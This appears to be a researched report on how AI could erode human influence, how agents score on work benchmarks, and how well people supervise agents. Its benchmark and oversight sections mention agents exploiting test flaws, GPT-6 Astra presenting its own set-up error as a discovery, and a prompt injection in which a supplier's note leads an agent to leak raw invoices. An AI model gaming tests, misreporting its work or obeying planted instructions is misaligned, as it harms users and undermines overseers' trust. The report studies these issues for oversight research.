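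Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep voting, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens would struggle to understand those laws well enough to object. Voters would keep their formal authority but lose effective control over decisions, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

*The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) gives a more precise reason why changes in work could weaken elections. In its model, people judge policies using knowledge from their jobs, and candidates put more effort into good policies when voters can recognise them. A customs specialist at a port understands inspection rules, but judging a plan to expand the port also requires knowledge of berths and railways. Coordinators, whose job is to fit these together, are better at judging such plans. If AI takes over specialist tasks, more people work as coordinators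 and the electorate understands complex policy better, but if it takes over coordination, people move into narrower jobs and understand it less. Firms ignore this effect, so even a small productivity gain can lead them to automate coordination when automating specialist work would be better for society. Surveys in the Netherlands and the euro area show that people know more about policy close to their work, though they don't test the effect on elections. The model assumes that people still have jobs.

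Owning shares might protect people better than voting, because shares pay an income that doesn't depend on a job or a government ministry. But many people own few or no shares, and those who do own them may have little control over the companies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems run and identifiable humans must own, so that harm can be traced to a responsible person. The owners would have a legal claim on the company, but AI managers would sign its contracts and dispose of its assets. Owners who could not follow these decisions would have formal authority over the company but little actual control.

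Kulveit and colleagues also cite a historical warning from the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats' descendants mostly remained rich, so the example is better evidence for a loss of relative influence than for destitution.

Governments could also tax the new wealth and share it out. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) shows why existing taxes may not raise enough to do this, since most European countries tax wages more heavily than capital. Suppose a government takes 40% of wages and 20% of capital income. If automation makes the economy 12% larger but cuts wages from 60% to 50% of income, tax revenue grows by only 5%. Capital's share of that revenue rises from a quarter to a third, which moves the government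 slightly closer to the position of an oil state, whose revenue depends little on its citizens' work.

In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario for the 27 EU countries, output grows by 12%. Public services could grow by 7.3% without straining the budget, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. If governments met that demand at existing tax rates, the deficit would widen by nearly one percentage point of output. This problem is manageable, and services could still improve. But this is a mild scenario in which everyone stays employed and wages rise.

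Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. A 10% rate would add ten cents to each dollar of use, and the government of the country where people use the AI would collect it. They would exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment. The tax might therefore not apply to much automated knowledge work, such as an agent paying a firm's suppliers.

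Even a well-designed tax would not resolve Kulveit and colleagues' deeper worry. Paying taxes gives workers some influence over the government, but redistribution would make people's incomes depend on the state's goodwill just as the state needed them less. This is a serious drawback, but it doesn't make redistribution pointless, because people with no income would have even less influence.

### Why people might accept it, or fight it

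Each replacement of people with AI agents may look like an improvement. Suppose a tax office replaces a thousand officials with agents, and refunds arrive in a day instead of a month. Taxpayers are right to be pleased, but one of those officials might someday have refused an order to investigate the opposition's donors, or told a newspaper about it. Nobody who welcomed the faster refund chose to give up that protection, and no single replacement removes it. The loss is an externality like the ones in the previous section, except that people lose influence instead of money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limiting AI would mean giving up real benefits, and that the more people had to give up, the more reason they would have to evade the limits.

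AI can also strengthen citizens. A tenant with a good AI lawyer can contest an eviction, and a voter can ask for a plain summary of a 900-page bill. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. Such tools would improve explicit control, perhaps greatly, but they would not restore the leverage people had when they could withhold work that others needed. How much losing that leverage matters depends on whether courts and elections continue to bind those in power.

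Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Organised resistance has changed the course of past technologies, and Jedlička expects mobilisation, counter-mobilisation and perhaps major conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they answer mainly that competitors will displace those who hold back. That answer is stronger for a single firm than for an electorate, which can bind all the firms in its country. People can also strike and withhold cooperation most effectively while their work is still necessary, which supports Jedlička's objection. But they would have to act before the harm was obvious, and rival countries might not follow.

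### Two attempts at observation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in individual conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, so that no person had to read private chats. On a test set, over 95% of the AI ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

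The ratings covered the risks that the chatbot would distort the user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements in the user's place, or take over decisions that ought to express the user's own values. Severe ratings were rare. The most common, for potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues regard such figures as lower bounds, because many users never come back to report a regret.

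They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, though a change in which users left ratings might explain the rise. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. That fits the worry that people will welcome their own loss of influence, but a thumbs-up may also mean that the advice was good.

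The study is far from testing the thesis. People can send inauthentic text messages or think clearly whether workers in their society have great bargaining power or none. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the individual kind. They suggest that the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone and the AI's values shape what the teams produce. Important work could then drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. Testing this would require following workplaces over time, but the study looked at single chats.

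*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studies institutions more directly. It covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and uses an AI model to find those about AI and work. The model's relevance judgments matched a human coder's in 97.8% of a sample of 538. Only 5,317 speeches, about one in 285, were relevant, though the topic was growing. Among the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were to promote and invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% to train workers and 2.3% to compensate them for losses. The largest regulation topic was copyright and the creative industries, at 36.1%, while the topics about control at work (algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight) together made up 13.0%.

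Organised opposition exists, as Jedlička would expect, but it is narrow. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat to work, and the radical left's main response was regulation. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly described it as an opportunity. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology and country.

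Governing parties' enthusiasm for AI could come from competition between states, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, or from politicians' belief that AI will make their voters richer. The speeches don't show which explanation is right, or whether governments' laws match what politicians say. More importantly, every government in the sample still depended on its people's work and taxes, so the study could not observe what happens when that dependence ends. To test that, researchers would need to follow countries as taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, and check whether laws and public spending still changed when voters' wishes did.

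## Tests of how much knowledge work agents can do

Firms and governments will need people for as long as agents can't do most of the work. How close agents seem to doing it depends heavily on the test. In 2026 the best agents could often finish programming tasks that take an expert a full working day, but they did acceptable work on only about one in six freelance projects. One research group tested them on tasks from its own office, and they met the standard for employees on none of them.

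### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. The agent tries each task six times. Reviewers check runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the test to earn its score,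 and correct the score if it did.

To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)ᵝ.

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and β is 1. On a four-hour task both sides equal 1, so the chance of success is 50%. On a one-hour task the odds are four to one in the agent's favour, a chance of 80%, and on a 16-hour task they are four to one against. The agent's 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

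The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a four-hour task in less than an hour. An agent can also work all night on easy material without having a long horizon, because METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a two-hour horizon should solve about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. When GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, it always solved roughly a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

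METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it solves to find where the curve crosses 50%, and it has been running out of tasks that agents fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, uses 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. An agent with a measured horizon of 30 hours might have a true horizon of 15 hours, or 100.

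On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in which it began to replace the measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but work that needs judgement lagged behind coding. For example, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

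The long-run trend is more certain than any single horizon. In the revised data, horizons double about every seven months when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

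A steady doubling of hours does not necessarily mean steady progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend to tasks that take weeks or months is assuming that difficulty will rise no more steeply over that range than over the previous one.

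### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers more varied work. It contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

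In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, or 38 projects, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. On a test of this size, chance alone could move the top score by four or five points, which is too little to explain a sixfold rise.

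A better setup may explain part of the improvement. The newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. A firm could reproduce this setup, so it doesn't make the result artificial, but it does make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best rate in December 2026 is probably higher than 15.8%.

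Many of the failures are close to usable. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring was far better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 failed in a worse way on an architectural project. It used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed, and a client would have had to open the model to find out. An automated judge that the Center tried put the success rates of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at more than twice the human evaluators' figures.

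The Center also tried to calculate time horizons for this work but couldn't, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish some jobs that take a person hours. In programming, the time a task takes people predicts fairly well how hard it is for agents, but a firm can't use the time its staff spend on their jobs to decide which ones an agent could take over.

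### Work in two offices

Freelance projects come with a complete brief, but office workers often have to work out what they are being asked to do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, therefore tested agents on its own staff's tasks. One of its researchers had tried this in February 2026, and AI failed every task. In October, the group gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. The group would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

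The agents were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models.

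In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard for employees (Hong, 2026). But before the October test Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt and the staff had partly automated it. If Epoch drops each task once agents master it, the test will always consist of tasks that agents haven't mastered, however much of the office's work they have taken over. It would help to report the number of dropped tasks alongside the score.

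OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. It estimates that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on code that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The same article reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, so these figures come from people with far more computing power than most offices could afford.

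The success rates also cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. People who know an agent's weaknesses keep unsuitable work for themselves, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers may hand over harder work, which would lower it. The rise in the success rate since March therefore doesn't directly measure how much agents' ability has improved, and could understate it.

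Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark results. Naam uses Epoch's index of general capability to estimate what METR's method would give for the same models. The resulting 80% time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own data imply and 41 times as long as Google's. On Naam's figures, OpenAI's 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes. Together with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, this means that agents' success rate on company work falls slowly as tasks get longer but is seldom very high, even for short tasks. The gap between the company and benchmark figures is less certain, because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations rather than METR's measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that researchers may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. Such tasks would lower the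 company figures but not those from a benchmark made up largely of tasks that people have already solved.

### Why the results differ

The tests differ in which work they include and in what they accept as success:

| Test | Work | Who judges | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Self-contained software tasks | Mostly a program | Passing the task's automatic test |
| Remote Labor Index | Commissioned freelance projects | Human evaluators | Work at least as good as the professional's |
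| Epoch's staff tasks | Regular work at a research group | Epoch, by its standard for employees | Meeting every requirement |
| OpenAI's figures | Tasks its researchers gave to agents | OpenAI's own estimate | Completion without help |

METR's tasks are scored automatically, which favours agents because they have had the most practice on work that a program can score. Developers can train AI most easily on such work. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This has worked well for coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody knows for months whether the choice was good.

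The people in METR's comparison are also at a disadvantage, because they start each task without background knowledge. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. An accountant who has dealt with a supplier for ten years might need five minutes to settle a query that would take a newcomer an hour. METR would count this as a one-hour task, but an agent that can do it has replaced only five minutes of the accountant's work.

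Automatic scoring is also more lenient. A program can pass all its tests and still be so badly organised that the next engineer has to rewrite it. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when they are scored on the whole result rather than only on automatic tests.

The required standard matters at least as much as the choice of tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each of them 65% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all ten only about 1% of the time. If it meets each requirement 95% of the time, it meets all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how Epoch's best agents could meet two-thirds of the requirements without completing any task. For the same reason, acceptable work could become common quite suddenly after a long period in which agents seemed not quite good enough.

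Many jobs need more reliability than any of these tests measures. A clerk who handles 300 invoices a day and gets 99% right makes three mistakes daily. With β at 1 in the formula above, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of less than ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the results. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate, though.

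Agents are not yet close to doing most knowledge work from start to finish at a professional standard, but they are improving fast on every test that has been repeated on newer models with published scores. These results don't show what share of all knowledge work agents can do, because none of the tests samples the full range, and law, public administration and negotiation hardly appear in them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges from early use of Fable 5.2 that it "almost" matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, with weak spots that are hard to describe. Mollick adds that this standard leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

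### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated agents. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra called that much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Naam, by contrast, argues that well-known scenarios built on such horizons far exceed what agents do inside AI companies.

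The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened an earlier AI forecast on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best people, was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029.

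How much knowledge work agents can do depends heavily on whether their success in mathematics carries over to work that is harder to check. A computer can often check whether a proof is right. METR's November results showed strong coding but useless test designs, which suggests that the success has not fully carried over so far. METR (2026) likewise found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

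AI research might be automated first and then speed up everything else. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, it reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it already had a "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) predicted an earlier date for automated AI research than before, after METR found that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Davidson was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, since experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and a shortage of computing power could slow progress.

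Cotra gives a reason why agents might become able to do very long projects sooner than the time horizon suggests. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one bug, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of jobs that each take a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up a project and others could carry out the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months' work cleanly enough might itself take two months.

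### What a test score leaves out

A tester who sets a task also gives the agent permission to do it, and the agent works in a test environment where nobody else's money or records are at stake. A firm has to decide separately whether an agent that can rank suppliers by urgency may also choose which of them to pay late. A time horizon doesn't help with that decision. It also doesn't show how often an agent broke the rules of the test, because METR corrects the scores of runs that cheated before it calculates the horizon.

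Each test also has a way of checking the agent's work, which an ordinary workplace may lack. METR has a scoring program for most of its tasks, and the Remote Labor Index has a finished professional version of every project. A firm that uses an agent to avoid paying a professional has no such version for comparison. Epoch's staff recognised that GPT-6 Astra's discovery was a mistake in its own set-up because they knew how to run the experiment themselves. A manager who saw only the written conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

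## Experiments on people who supervise agents

A manager who rarely sees an agent fail gets little practice at noticing when it does. In one experiment, more than a thousand people each reviewed requests that included a planted dangerous command, and about six in seven approved it.

Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Psychologists described it long before AI agents existed, in people who supervised autopilots and industrial plants. They also described complacency, in which people watch a machine less closely the longer it works well.

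Both are hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. A manager who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time, and she may not hear about her mistakes for weeks. If she reads carefully, she might catch 90% of the frauds and wrongly query 1% of the honest payments. Over 10,000 payments, she would stop nine of the ten frauds and hold up about 100 honest payments. About eleven of every twelve payments she queried would be honest, and each of those queries would annoy a supplier and strengthen her belief that the agent is usually right.

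### A dangerous command in a routine session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users to approve its commands one at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic began giving this job to a classifier, an AI program that blocks commands it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

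Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

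The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The two sets overlap as follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the classifier would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), which is 800 more than people alone and six more than the classifier alone.

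People also caught fewer of the commands the classifier missed than their overall score suggests. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They stopped only six, probably because the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognise. But the testers had to answer every prompt. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

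Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the testers' decline, but so could differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest were the ones who reached 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Fatigue can't be the only reason testers missed dangerous commands, because about five out of six got through even early in a session.

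Anthropic sells the product and published the result to justify a change to it. The testers also had no stake in the code, whereas a developer who approves the wrong command might lose a week's work. And Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, though a program that blocked everything would score 100%. These problems don't easily explain such a wide gap between people and the classifier, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

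### Failing to look and failing to understand

The testers who approved a dangerous command may not have read it, or may have read it without seeing the danger. Fewer prompts might help someone who has stopped reading, but not someone who can't tell what a command does.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed 36 people through six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome (39%).

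Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had fixed the fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, the average rating was 4.30 when they had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they had not. The share of faults they fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

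In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues used logs, messages and video to work out how far participants got towards such a test. The 43 unfixed faults break down like this:

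| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

Only the six cases in the first row are clearly failures to look. In the 14 cases in the last three rows, people made a real effort but didn't understand enough to finish the job. The 23 general checks could belong to either group. Someone may ask the agent to "check" its own code because she can't think what might be wrong or because she doesn't care enough to think about it.

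Participants who understood programming better fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to check beyond the minimum, but they were better at choosing what to check. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

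An employer would struggle to spot good reviewing from activity logs. When participants fixed a silent fault, they spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They also took 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task with failed checks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The pattern is consistent with complacency, but the evidence is weak because only six people were in the second group.

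### What the screen shows

Permission prompts sometimes leave out information the reviewer needs to understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a fuller prompt helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

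Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, made 12 such decisions each. Those who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log lowered it to 33%. The last display gave the same facts as the log but also stated the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoices, and people who saw it approved 24%. The log raised the typical decision time from 16 to 39 seconds, and the display that stated the consequence brought it down to 33 seconds.

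The final improvement is uncertain because the data are also compatible with no difference between the last two displays. When violations ran through several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

Fuller prompts also made people slightly more suspicious of legitimate requests, which they refused 8% of the time with the short description and 14% with the last display. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the extra refusals were worthwhile. If only one in a thousand were unsafe and people behaved the same way, then of every 10,000 requests, people shown the last display would stop about three more unsafe ones and refuse about 580 more legitimate ones.

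A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, the display listed every step with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

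The second study compared three kinds of summary of the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist took almost nine minutes a task, compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable even when one of its steps is wrong.

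For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record of steps and compared this version with the original display. People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new version and 35 with the original, which is no meaningful difference. With the new version, they identified wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they missed a wrong answer they were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. The ticks may have reassured people, though with 12 participants the size of the effect is very uncertain.

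Warnings help people notice tampering more when they interrupt the work. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of warning on 303 people: a notice at the start, a constant reminder, and an alert that stopped the work when an agent's output looked suspicious. A quarter of those who got the alert noticed that someone had tampered with the agent, compared with fewer than a tenth of those who got the notice at the start. Most people missed the tampering even with the alert, and technical experts did no better than others.

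### How often to ask, and about what

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of agents that ask permission. It also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue on purpose. An obvious remedy is for agents to ask less often.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60% of the overreach. Another group decided only the ten actions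 an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach, and blocked 54%.

The remaining group wrote rules in advance telling the assistant whether to go ahead, ask or never act when it came to spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who decided every action. The rule-writers may have approved more because writing rules made them feel that the assistant was already under control, but the experiment doesn't establish this. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

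Two features of the study weaken the comparison. Yan recruited some participants only for the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Some of the overreach was also arguably welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people who decided every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. A session of 18 actions may also be too short for fatigue to matter much.

The timing of checks matters too. If an agent makes a mistake early and the user checks only at the end, everything after the mistake may need redoing. Checking every step avoids this but can take as long as doing the work by hand. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed checkpoints where they expected to save the most time. The 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred working this way. The time saved doesn't show that they would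 catch more faults in work they had no reason to suspect.

People may judge a whole plan more carefully than a single command, because a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most single commands are probably harmless, so these figures don't measure how many faults people catch. A review of the plan also couldn't have caught the leak to the auditor, which began after work had started.

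People say they check less when they are rushed or the stakes seem low. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. But knowing that the stakes are high may not be enough to make people catch problems. Participants in *Are You Sure?* rated a medical task as the most dangerous, and nearly all still missed the tampering. None of these experiments randomly varied what people stood to lose.

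Nor did any of them vary how rare the faults were. Across the experiments, people did worse where faults were rarer:

| Experiment | How common the faults were | Faults stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Half of all requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |
| Yan | Seven of 18 actions | 40% to 60%, depending on the arrangement |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent faults in two of six tasks | 39% |
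| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 14% |

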